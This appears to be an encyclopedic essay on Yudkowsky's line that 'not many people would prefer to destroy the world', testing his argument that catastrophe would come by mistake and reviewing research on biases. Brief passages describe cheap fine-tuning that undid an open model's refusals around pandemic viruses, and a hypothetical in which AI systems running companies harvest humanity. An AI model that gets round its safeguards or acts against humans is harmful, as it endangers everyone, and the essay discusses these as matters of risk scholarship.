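# Yudkowsky's line "not many people would prefer to destroy the world"

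## The sentence, its source and how it is quoted

"All else being equal, not many people would prefer to destroy the world" is the first sentence of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality. The sentence begins a four-sentence argument, which concludes that anyone who destroys the world will probably do it by mistake. The rest of the chapter, nearly thirty pages with its references, surveys psychological experiments on how people misjudge risks.

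### The four sentences

After the opening sentence, Yudkowsky lists the groups usually blamed, "faceless corporations, meddling governments, reckless scientists", and points out that they all need a world in which to pursue "profit, order, tenure, or other villainies". If extinction comes slowly enough for anyone to notice, he adds, the people who caused it will likely be astonished at what they have done. He concludes that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake."

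Yudkowsky's list of villains is a joke, but it also supports his argument. He calls them "agents of doom" in comic-book language, yet they want money, a quiet country and a permanent university post. A professor cannot keep a post at a university that no longer exists, and a company cannot make a profit without customers. So even a reader who thinks the worst of corporations, governments and scientists has no reason, on that account, to think that they want the world to end.

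Yudkowsky writes of destroying "the world", then of "our extinction", then of the destruction of "the Earth", as if these were the same event. But a pandemic could kill every human and leave the planet and most of its other inhabitants much as they were. His argument doesn't require the planet to be destroyed, because human extinction would be enough to end profit, order and tenure, as would a collapse of civilization that left survivors.

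The field has separate terms for such outcomes. A *global catastrophic risk* is a possible event that would do serious harm worldwide; the book's editors would count one that killed ten million people. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with coining the second term in 2002, and dates the idea to the end of the Second World War, when humanity first became able to annihilate itself. The influenza of 1918, which killed 25 to 50 million people by Yudkowsky's figures, was a global catastrophe but nowhere near an existential one. The book's title uses the broader term, but its fifth chapter opens with existential risk.

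"Mistake" here covers any case in which people cause a catastrophe they did not aim at, which is broader than the everyday sense of a slip. "Malice" covers cases in which the catastrophe is the aim. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, draws almost the same distinction between "error" and "terror", and adds that it depends on the intentions behind a disaster, not its size. Someone who knowingly accepts a real chance of catastrophe for the sake of another goal does not fit comfortably into either category, and that case matters a good deal to whether the argument succeeds.

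### The author, the book and the dates

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Palo Alto, California. A 2009 report in The New Atlantis on his conference talk "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks" called him one of the institute's founders. The institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace that idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

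Bostrom, then at Oxford, and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book. It covers dangers that specialists usually study separately, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, nanotechnology and accidents in physics experiments. In his conclusion, Yudkowsky answers the objection that asteroids and engineered viruses are so different that each should be left to its own experts. He imagines a committee assessing a possible physics disaster. It must include physicists, but someone on it should also know how dangerous it is to have an answer in mind before finishing the question. Ideally that person is also a physicist. Yudkowsky doubts that a scholar of human error who cannot read the equations could check the work of physicists unfamiliar with the subject of human error.

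That is the argument for including a chapter on psychology in such a book. It is chapter 5, on pages 91 to 119, among the background chapters that come before those on particular hazards. Yudkowsky also wrote chapter 15, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), on pages 308 to 345.

The text is older than the book. On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky announced drafts of both chapters in a message headed *Two draft papers*. He sent it to several mailing lists, most of them for people interested in artificial intelligence or in transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology. He described the chapter on biases as an introduction that should help anyone new to the experiments, and advised anyone planning to read both chapters to start with it. He wrote that he had little time left for editing but could still correct gross mistakes.

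*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft dated 31 August 2006, has the same opening paragraph, word for word, that Oxford printed two years later. Changes elsewhere were light. American "judgment" and "program" became British "judgement" and "programme", and "swan happens" became "swans happen". The printed version also adds a footnote, which Yudkowsky credits to Ćirković, about a prehistoric eruption that may have nearly wiped out humanity.

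Yudkowsky (2007) also put the draft on his own website, under a licence that lets anyone copy and distribute it if they credit him and don't change the text. Readers could therefore get the whole chapter free before the book came out, and many seem to have first read it that way. BibBase, a bibliography site, still uses the draft's spelling of the title in its entry for Yudkowsky (2008), although the entry gives the printed book's page numbers.

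### What follows the opening paragraph

Yudkowsky moves directly from "by mistake" to the heuristics and biases programme, the branch of psychology that studies mistakes of judgement. A *heuristic* is a quick mental method that gives a good approximate answer in many cases. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which works much of the time. A *bias* is a systematic error that comes from a heuristic or from a motive, such as wanting a conclusion to be true. If people's errors were random, they would tend to cancel out and a large enough committee would judge fairly well, but a bias pushes most of its members the same way.

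Yudkowsky's first illustration is invented. Substance P is an explosive powerful enough to wreck the planet, and a strong enough radio signal will set it off. The world's leading expert, who discovered it and has worked with it for thirty years, puts the threshold at around 4,000 terawatts. Asked for a range, the expert is 99% confident that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99% confident that it is below 80,000. Asked about 10 terawatts, the expert says that is impossible. Nobody in the story wishes anyone harm, and a competent practitioner would ask the same kind of questions. Yudkowsky notes that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a pioneering estimate of the risk of nuclear accidents, used the same method of questioning experts. He thinks it invites at least two serious errors, and he returns to the example later in the chapter. The story comes directly after the argument about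 mistakes and gives a fair idea of the kind he means, which is a confident number from a well-meaning person who knows the subject better than anybody.

The body of the chapter has ten sections, each on a particular error: availability (judging by ease of recall), hindsight bias, "Black Swans" (rare events with enormous effects), the conjunction fallacy (rating a detailed story as more likely than a simpler one it contains), confirmation bias, anchoring on irrelevant numbers, the affect heuristic (judging by a general feeling of good or bad), scope neglect, overconfidence, and bystander apathy, which Yudkowsky notes he borrowed from social psychology. He then gives a "final caution" against using this knowledge as ammunition against people one disagrees with, followed by a conclusion.

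In the conclusion, Yudkowsky connects the experiments to the first paragraph. He notes that paying people to answer correctly commonly fails to remove a bias, because they weren't making mistakes on purpose and didn't know how to do better. He infers that telling them the survival of humankind was at stake wouldn't show them how, either. Without a step like this, a reader could accept that few people want to destroy the world and still expect people to be careful enough not to.

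### How the line travels

Readers recommend the chapter more readily than they quote its first sentence. It is the only further reading listed on the *Cognitive bias* page of the EA Forum, a site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The writer Ben Casnocha, in *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), called it the best discussion of its subject that he had read and quoted it at length, but his extracts start with the section on availability, after the argument about mistakes. CBS News carried Casnocha's post on its website. A few weeks after Casnocha, the blog Between Both Worlds quoted a passage from late in the chapter in its post *Existential Risks* (2007), starting where Yudkowsky describes harmful habits of thought he had noticed in people discussing existential risks. Others have quoted the next lines, on how calmly people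 can talk about human extinction.

All these readers wanted the psychology and didn't need the opening paragraph. It is the most quotable part of the chapter, but the two quotation collections that use it, QuoteProject and openquotes, both leave out the beginning. Each prints the same two sentences, the one about horrified realization and the one that ends "by mistake". Openquotes also includes the start of the chapter's next paragraph, with the American spelling "program", so its compiler probably worked from the free draft or from something copied from it.

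Verbatim quotations of the first sentence are scarce, though a couple of quotation sites and some blog posts make a small sample, and the sentence may well appear in printed books or old forum threads. A line from Yudkowsky's other chapter in the same volume did catch on. Torres explained in *Agential Risks* how a machine might wipe out humanity without malice by quoting Yudkowsky's "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", followed by the remark that people are made of atoms which it can use for something else. Like the line about corporations and tenure, this one describes the world ending as a side effect of somebody wanting something else.

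### What a shorter version loses

The first four words, "All else being equal", are the easiest to drop when quoting the sentence. Economists and philosophers use the phrase to hold everything fixed except the one thing under discussion. Given a choice between a destroyed world and the same world intact, with no other difference, not many people would choose the destroyed one. Yudkowsky cites no evidence for this claim, which hardly needs any, although the chapter cites a study for nearly everything else.

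It also claims very little. It leaves open what people do when other things are *not* equal: what a general will risk to avoid losing a war, say, or what chance of disaster a company will accept in return for a fortune. Cut to "not many people would prefer to destroy the world", the sentence turns into a flat statement about what people are like, and a reader can easily take it as a prediction of how they will behave. (Even then it says "not many", which is some way from "nobody".)

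The quotation sites, by contrast, keep the conclusion and cut the premises. They leave out the corporations, governments and scientists that "the doers of the deed" refers to, along with the reason for expecting them to be surprised. QuoteProject interprets the line to mean that humanity might bring about its own end "through ignorance or carelessness", and suggests using it in a lecture on environmental ethics. Ignorance is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but carelessness isn't really, since his expert on Substance P has carefully studied a single explosive for thirty years. Someone who takes the warning to be about carelessness will conclude that the remedy is to try harder, which the experiments in the chapter do little to support.

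Quoting only the first sentence loses the most meaning. On its own it sounds reassuring, as if the world is fairly safe because most people are decent, or at least have selfish reasons to keep it intact. Yudkowsky meant it as a warning, and he said so when he repeated the point at the start of his chapter on artificial intelligence (which the institute also publishes in Chinese as *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*). He writes there that few people would deliberately choose to destroy the world, and therefore the scenario to worry about is somebody destroying it by mistake. Hardly anyone would press a button knowing that it would cause a global catastrophe, but if people are prone to feel quite sure of what a button does and be wrong, that is cause for alarm.

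## Does it follow that the world would be destroyed by mistake?

Yudkowsky's opening paragraph moves quickly, and it is easier to test in steps:

1. Few people want to destroy the world.
2. Selfish or reckless people still need a world in which to get what they want.
3. So people who destroy the world will be surprised to find that they have.
4. So they will probably have done it by mistake.

None of this covers natural disasters. An asteroid has no aims, so its impact is neither a mistake nor malice, and Torres puts asteroids and supervolcanoes in a separate class from the risks that people create. Yudkowsky writes of "the doers of the deed", so he probably means catastrophes that people cause. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because people who are able to deflect an asteroid may fail to do so. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, imagine a terrorist sympathiser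 inside NASA who delays a deflection mission until it is too late, killing everyone without directly harming anyone.

A bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from how few people want to destroy the world. Hardly anyone wants to rob a bank, yet practically all bank robberies are deliberate. Whether a catastrophe would *probably* be a mistake depends on how often people would cause one by accident compared with how often they would manage it on purpose, and Yudkowsky's paragraph covers only what people want.

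### Who would press the button

The subtitle of astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Hour* lists both "terror" and "error" among the threats to humankind. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote his warning about a world with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one irrational act or one slip would be enough to set it off.

Torres asks who would press such a button, intending to end the species, if everyone on Earth had one. That person would have to be content to die and want every other human dead. Most of the people who first come to mind don't meet both conditions. North Korea's leaders want to stay in power, the Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland, and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East. None of them could get what they wanted if everyone were dead. Even suicide bombers usually die so that some other people can go on living.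 Torres found apocalyptic religious movements that hoped for mass killing and others that chose mass suicide, but no notable one that combined the two.

A few types of people might still choose to destroy the world. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre would have pressed the button if they'd had one. An environmental extremist who believes that other species can recover only once humans are gone might press it too, as might a believer who thinks God wants the world to end now. In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that someone who cares only about reducing suffering seems to have a duty to kill everyone painlessly, since the dead don't suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no group that has adopted this as its platform, but they did find a 1989 notice in *Earth First! Journal* asking for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare everything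 else.

The claim that few people want to destroy the world holds up, provided "few" is not taken to mean "none". Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will come to see killing everyone as the solution to their problems.

More people count as wanting to "destroy the world" if the phrase includes aims short of killing everyone. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, ending civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", wanted to bring down industrial society but did not want human extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to set off a catastrophic war, but its members expected to survive it. Neither would have pressed a button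 that killed everyone, but either could have permanently damaged humanity's prospects with the right weapon.

Neither had that weapon, which is the main reason Kallenborn and Ackerman are sceptical of the whole danger. Police found that Aum had enough sarin to kill more than four million people, by one historian's estimate, but the subway attack killed thirteen. Of the weapons that already exist, Kallenborn and Ackerman think only engineered microbes could plausibly let terrorists threaten humanity on their own, and even a very bad epidemic would face natural limits and human countermeasures. Terrorists couldn't collect enough nuclear warheads, so they would have to trick governments into firing theirs, perhaps by making an early-warning system show a false missile attack, and hope that the governments reacted as planned. Any of this would be much harder for a lone fanatic than for a group,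 but a group needs several people who share the same unusual wish. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to end humanity in the near to medium term, though they say artificial intelligence could lower the barriers considerably.

### How many people have a button

Torres gives the accidental side a number in *Who would destroy the world?* Suppose that 500 people, out of ten billion, have a doomsday button, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. Each person has a 0.99 chance of getting through the decade without a slip. If the slips are independent, the chance that all 500 get through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.007. The chance of disaster is therefore

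1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%.

Torres made up the 1% figure as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each person's chance were one in 10,000, the risk from the same 500 people would be about 5%.

Let *p* be the chance that a person with access presses by accident, and *q* the chance that they press on purpose. The same formula applies to malice, so with *n* such people, the chance that at least one presses on purpose is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Nobody knows *q*, so the values below are invented too. A *q* of one in a billion would mean about eight people on Earth, which roughly matches Kallenborn and Ackerman's "handful".

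| People with access | If *q* is one in a million | If *q* is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | practically certain | 99.97% |

That so few people want to destroy the world is very reassuring in the top row and no comfort at all in the bottom one. (The table also treats people with access as a random sample, which they wouldn't be. Armies and laboratories try to keep dangerous people out, and dangerous people try to get in.)

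In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything), the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) discusses how far access will spread. He starts from Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a technology, cheap and easy to make, that could end humanity. If it exists, a superintelligence might find it quickly and spare its users the years of training that such work now takes. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that the refusals will hold. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen worries that AI may increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence" for groups like Aum.

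Giving more people a button raises the risk of both accidental and malicious presses, but doesn't by itself change which is likelier to come first. Suppose everybody has the same small probability *p* of pressing it by accident and *q* of pressing it out of malice. The chance that the first press is an accident is then about *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many people have access. With Torres's 1% for accidents and one in a million for malice, that chance is 99.99%.

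With real hazards, unlike buttons, a deliberate act is probably more likely than an accident to end the world. An accidental leak releases whatever the laboratory was working on, in one place, and the staff will probably raise the alarm. Somebody who wants everyone dead can choose the pathogen and where to release it, keep quiet, and try again. So the comparison has to include the chance *a* that an accident ends the world and the chance *b* that a deliberate act does. "Probably by mistake" is then true only if *pa* is greater than *qb*. On the invented figures above, a deliberate act would have to be 10,000 times as likely as an accident to end the world for the two risks to be equal. With a smaller *p* or a larger *q*, that ratio would be much lower.

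No one has measured any of these four quantities, and a catastrophe of this size has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Torres points to smaller accidents, such as false alarms that brought countries close to nuclear war, and a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. These errors happened in institutions with the means to do enormous harm, which most people who would like to do such harm lack. As long as weapons stay hard to get and few people want to use them, a catastrophe that people cause is much more likely to be unintended than intended. Yudkowsky's paragraph doesn't mention the first of these conditions.

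### The knowing gamble

An unintended catastrophe isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone can see that a project might end in disaster, go ahead for the sake of the reward, and bring about the disaster.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge scholar of societal collapse, blames global catastrophic risk on people who do roughly this. He calls them "agents of doom", a phrase Yudkowsky also uses in his first paragraph, but Kemp means it seriously. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from a very few rich, secretive groups, including the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) introduces his BBC article with his own summary of the cause, "secretive, unchecked, power". Torres wants to study these powerful groups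 and the would-be killers together.

Kemp doesn't need to suppose that an oil company wants the world to end. He can accept that it needs customers and still hold it responsible for the danger it creates on the way to its profits. Yudkowsky's point about villains needing a world gives them a reason not to want a catastrophe, but only a limited reason not to risk one. Suppose an executive values life as it is at *L*, would gain *G* from a risky project, and puts the chance that the project kills everyone at *r*. On purely selfish grounds the project is worth doing when

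(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*.

If *r* is 1%, the gamble looks worthwhile to the executive as long as the prize is worth slightly more than a hundredth of everything they have to lose. This calculation leaves out what the other eight billion people would lose. If a rival will run the same risk anyway, holding back protects very little, so the gamble looks even better.

If the executive has judged the odds correctly and loses, nobody has made a factual error and nobody should be surprised. The argument fails at its third step, where Yudkowsky infers surprise from the fact that the culprits needed a world. He can conclude only that they probably won't have wanted the outcome. The gamble is a mistake if the executive had the odds badly wrong, for example by thinking *r* was one in a million when it was one in ten.

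Nielsen considers almost exactly Yudkowsky's first premise as an objection to his own fears. The objection is that most people don't want to blow up the world, so it should be enough to keep an eye on the few who do. "That's fair enough", he replies, but a lot of people strongly want power over others. He notes that colonial powers often destroyed whole peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way. He expects that when dangerous technology confers power, competition will push people towards using more and more of it.

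Yudkowsky had once argued for such a gamble himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from the same year as the chapter, he describes realizing in late 2002 what his 1997 plans for building an AI would have done. He had claimed to take the risk of a fundamental mistake into account, and had "argued reasons to tolerate the risk", but he writes that the possibility "had never been really real to me". This is hard to classify, because he had acknowledged the danger, as in a gamble, but hadn't believed in it, which makes it closer to a mistake.

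Yudkowsky suspected that other would-be builders of AI were in the same position, though he admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. He thought they could easily imagine a rival building AI first, but could not imagine nearly as vividly saying "Oops" and then hearing six billion bodies hit the ground. One of them, whom Yudkowsky had talked out of a careless design, reacted much as the chapter predicts and cried out that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky avoided saying this about himself because he thought it would be a way of feeling important.

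His later view is more pessimistic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, even if its builders were careful and meant well.

### Whose intention counts

With AI there may be more than one party whose intentions matter. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes in which AI kills all or almost all humans by asking whether anyone intended to kill, and if so who. They write a story for each answer:

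- **Nobody.** Robots take over the economy, farmland goes to solar panels because they earn more than crops, and people starve.
- **States.** Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically, and a border violation escalates into a world war.
- **An institution.** A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip.
- **Individuals.** Groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack in a simulated world until it works.
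- **The AI itself.** AI systems that run companies harvest the living world, people included, for materials and fuel.

Critch and Tsimerman count four of the five stories as intentional. They borrow a principle from homicide law that if someone sets out to kill one person and also kills a crowd, all the deaths are murder. By that principle, a war that gets out of control is an intentional omnicide (the killing of everyone) even if each side meant to kill only its enemies. But humans set out to kill everyone in only one of the five stories, the one about individuals. If malice means aiming at the catastrophe itself, the warring states caused extinction by mistake, and the company took the risk of causing it.

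Torres describes a similar case, in which a state that wants to dominate its region with nuclear missiles has to guess how many it can fire without causing a nuclear winter that kills everybody. If it guesses too high, it commits mass murder on purpose but ends the world by mistake. Whether "probably by mistake" is true can therefore depend on how one classifies such cases. Critch and Tsimerman offer the five stories as possibilities and attach no probabilities, so we can't tell from them how common each kind would be.

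The last story is the hardest to fit with Yudkowsky's paragraph. The machines kill deliberately, but the people who built them wanted a profitable product and would be horrified, so "by mistake" is still true of the people. If the AI also counts as an agent, however, its dependence on the world no longer protects anybody. A company needs customers to make a profit, whereas the AI systems in Critch and Tsimerman's story have already built an economy that doesn't need human beings before they kill the ones who are left.

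### Whether high stakes make people reason better

Yudkowsky thinks wanting to get something right doesn't give people the skill to do it, so most people's wish to survive may make them careful without preventing a fatal mistake. He supports this with one experiment, which Kachelmeier and Shehata reported in *Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives* (1992). They ran it in China, where they could afford prizes that were very large by local standards. In the highest-paying condition, people earned three times their normal monthly income in a two-hour session. The researchers asked each person what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 5% chance of $100, for example, is worth $5 on average.

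Larger prizes changed how much risk people were willing to take, but even at the highest stakes, people demanded well over the average value for tickets with a small chance of winning. This only partly supports Yudkowsky, because the stakes did affect some behaviour. The high prices also may not be an error, since someone who enjoys a long shot can reasonably value one highly.

A later experiment fits his claim much better, because its questions have right answers. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered questions on one bias with no bonus, then questions on a different bias with a bonus. The bonus was randomly set at either $1.30, about the usual size for a laboratory, or $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income.

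In one of the problems, people estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive at a screening. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 95 of the 990 who don't have it. Only 8 of the 103 positive tests are correct, so the answer is a little under 8%. People usually guess far too high because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is. Other tasks tested whether an irrelevant number swayed people's estimates, whether they could work out which cards to turn over to check a rule, and whether they could resist the obvious wrong answer to a trick question.

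Students offered the large bonus spent about 40% longer on their answers, but in five of the six tasks their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of students playing for $1.30. They improved a little on the trick questions, which mostly require slowing down. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the task. Enke and colleagues can't exclude small gains, and for some tasks the data are consistent with an improvement of up to 18 percentage points, but the large bonus didn't come close to removing any of the biases.

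They also asked 68 people with training in experimental economics, some of them professionals, to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% with ordinary payments and by another 25% with very large ones. Evidently, many who study the question believe that people will get it right when it really matters.

The students were working alone for at most a month's income, whereas a government deciding something that could destroy the world would have far more at stake and more help. An institution with years to prepare can test its assumptions, hire a statistician, or pay somebody to look for the flaw in its plan. But it has to suspect a flaw before it will pay for the search, and the large bonus didn't prompt that kind of doubt. Enke and colleagues found that the students playing for $130 were almost exactly as confident in their answers as the rest.

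## How people misjudge the probability of a catastrophe

The expert on Substance P first guessed a threshold of 4,000 terawatts, then gave a range of 500 to 80,000. Yudkowsky sees no logical flaw in questioning an expert this way, but he thinks it can lead the expert to keep the range too close to the first guess and to be too confident in that range.

In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky told sceptical readers that researchers had already tried "the obvious manipulations" and found the results robust. Since then, psychologists have rerun many of the classic experiments with larger samples, often publishing their plans before collecting data (preregistration). Some of the effects have held up much better than others.

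### The first guess and the range around it

Asking for a best guess first gives the expert a starting number, here 4,000. Yudkowsky expects the expert to move down from it until the values start to sound improbable, stop there, and then do the same going up. People who work this way tend to stop too soon, which makes the range too narrow. Psychologists call the influence of a starting number *anchoring*.

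The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. The wheel stopped at a low number for some people and at 65 for others. Each person judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after 65, even though everyone had seen the number come from a wheel.

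Anchoring in general has held up well, but anchoring on random numbers looks weaker. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Random numbers like the wheel's had less effect, or none. Incentives and attempts to correct the bias also seemed to reduce anchoring, whereas Yudkowsky had written that they did little or nothing. In Nairobi, though, even incentives worth a month's income did little to remove most biases. The weakness of random anchors doesn't apply to the expert on Substance P, whose first guess isn't random.

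There is less support for the explanation that people stop adjusting too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that if people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. In one of their studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, with a hint that the true length was either below a figure twice as long or above one about half as long. Estimates averaged almost 1,600 km more with the high hints than with the low ones, but a two-minute limit didn't make the effect significantly stronger. Time didn't matter in the other three studies either.

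That doesn't quite settle the question for Substance P, because Röseler and colleagues supplied all the anchors, while the expert produced one unaided. The people with a time limit in the river study also didn't report feeling more hurried than the rest. Whatever the mechanism, asking for the range before the best guess would be an easy precaution.

### Ninety-nine per cent sure

The expert's range might well be too narrow even without an anchor. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for 98% ranges, like the expert's, on quantities such as total US egg production. In 1,000 answers, the true value should have fallen outside the range about 20 times, but it did so 426 times. These people were badly *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence didn't match how often they were right.

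Changing the instructions made little difference. When Alpert and Raiffa asked another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, 38% of the true figures still fell outside that range. Training worked better, and people who saw their scores and heard a long explanation of calibration cut their misses from 34% to 19%, though they were aiming for 2%.

If the expert were no better calibrated than Alpert and Raiffa's participants, there would be a 43% chance that the threshold for Substance P lay outside the stated range. The expert has studied the explosive for thirty years, whereas few of those participants can have studied egg production, one of the topics they were asked about. But Yudkowsky also cites professionals who were overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range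 meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed. Because the engineers were predicting the same embankment, this is closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. In another study, when doctors put the chance of pneumonia at 88% on average, fewer than 20% of the patients had it. The doctors overestimated a danger, so overconfidence doesn't always make people complacent.

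Very high confidence is the hardest to justify. In a study that Yudkowsky quotes, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They did reasonably well at odds of up to 3 to 1. Above that, their accuracy fell far behind their confidence:

| Odds people gave | Correct answers if the odds were accurate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
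| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

Yudkowsky suggests treating an expert's "a million to one" as something like 20 to 1, a conversion he calls rough. He exempts figures based on accident records or a precise, well-tested model, since otherwise nobody could trust the odds on a lottery ticket. For overconfidence in general, he relies on a 1982 review of 34 experiments that found the effect almost everywhere. The review predates preregistration by many years, so it is weaker support than the recent work on anchoring.

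The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 greatly underestimated its yield. By Yudkowsky's figures, they expected four to eight megatons and got 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) puts the expected yield at six, which makes the actual yield two and a half times as large. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and killed some, though the number of deaths is disputed. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that one of them, lithium-7, would play no part in the explosion. Instead, it turned into tritium, a fuel for the bomb. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the designers had left this reaction out of their calculation.

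Nielsen points out that in 1946 physicists had also investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it couldn't. An outsider looking at the two calculations before the test would have struggled to tell which one to trust.

### Dangers nobody remembers

Someone who hasn't calculated a probability may judge it by whatever examples come to mind. In the research on availability that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up study compared such errors with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers and found strong correlations, of 0.85 and 0.89. These don't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, because editors and readers may both find murder more interesting than diabetes.

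Memory can also limit what people prepare for. Research on flood plains found that residents treated recent floods as the worst that could happen, and many refused flood insurance even when it was heavily subsidised. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then take fewer precautions, and a big flood does so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction, since humanity has never experienced one and nobody would survive to remember it. But availability can also push estimates up, because people have seen the end of the world many times in films. Yudkowsky complains that news stories about artificial intelligence mention the *Terminator* films as though they were a historical precedent, which he calls "generalization from fictional evidence". A reader might therefore worry too much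 about catastrophes that appear in popular films and too little about those that don't.

### Surprises that look obvious afterwards

After a disaster, people often think they could have seen it coming. This is an example of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows it happened. In one of the 1975 experiments that began this research, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and judged how likely each of four endings had been. Four groups each heard that a different ending was the real one. Every group rated the ending it had heard as substantially more likely than the other groups did.

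Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in judgments of negligence. Their case, based on a real one, involved a city that chose not to hire anyone to watch a drawbridge over the winter. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the people who knew only what the city had known thought it should have hired someone, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the river had flooded. Explicitly telling people to avoid hindsight made no difference, though a warning might work better if people heard it before the evidence.

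Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, about half the size of the anchoring effect. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original work and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when all its comparisons were pooled. The other failure may not be independent of this one, since both looked at depression and their results are worded almost identically.

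Blank, Kieslich and colleagues raised the most recent doubts about hindsight bias. They tested in 2026 whether preregistration protects against it and found no support for the idea. In a passage that Rubin quotes, they conclude that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is. Hindsight bias probably exists, but it occurs much less reliably than Yudkowsky suggests in his chapter.

Where hindsight bias does occur, it can make the past look calmer than it was. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb blames hindsight and availability for people's failure to prepare for what he calls Black Swans, rare events with enormous effects.

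A simple bet shows how such an event can stay hidden. Suppose that each round pays $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. On average a player loses

0.02 × $1,000 − 0.98 × $10 = $10.20

per round. Yet the chance of winning 34 rounds in a row is 0.98^34, or about 50%, so half of all players would reach that point thinking they had found a steady source of money.

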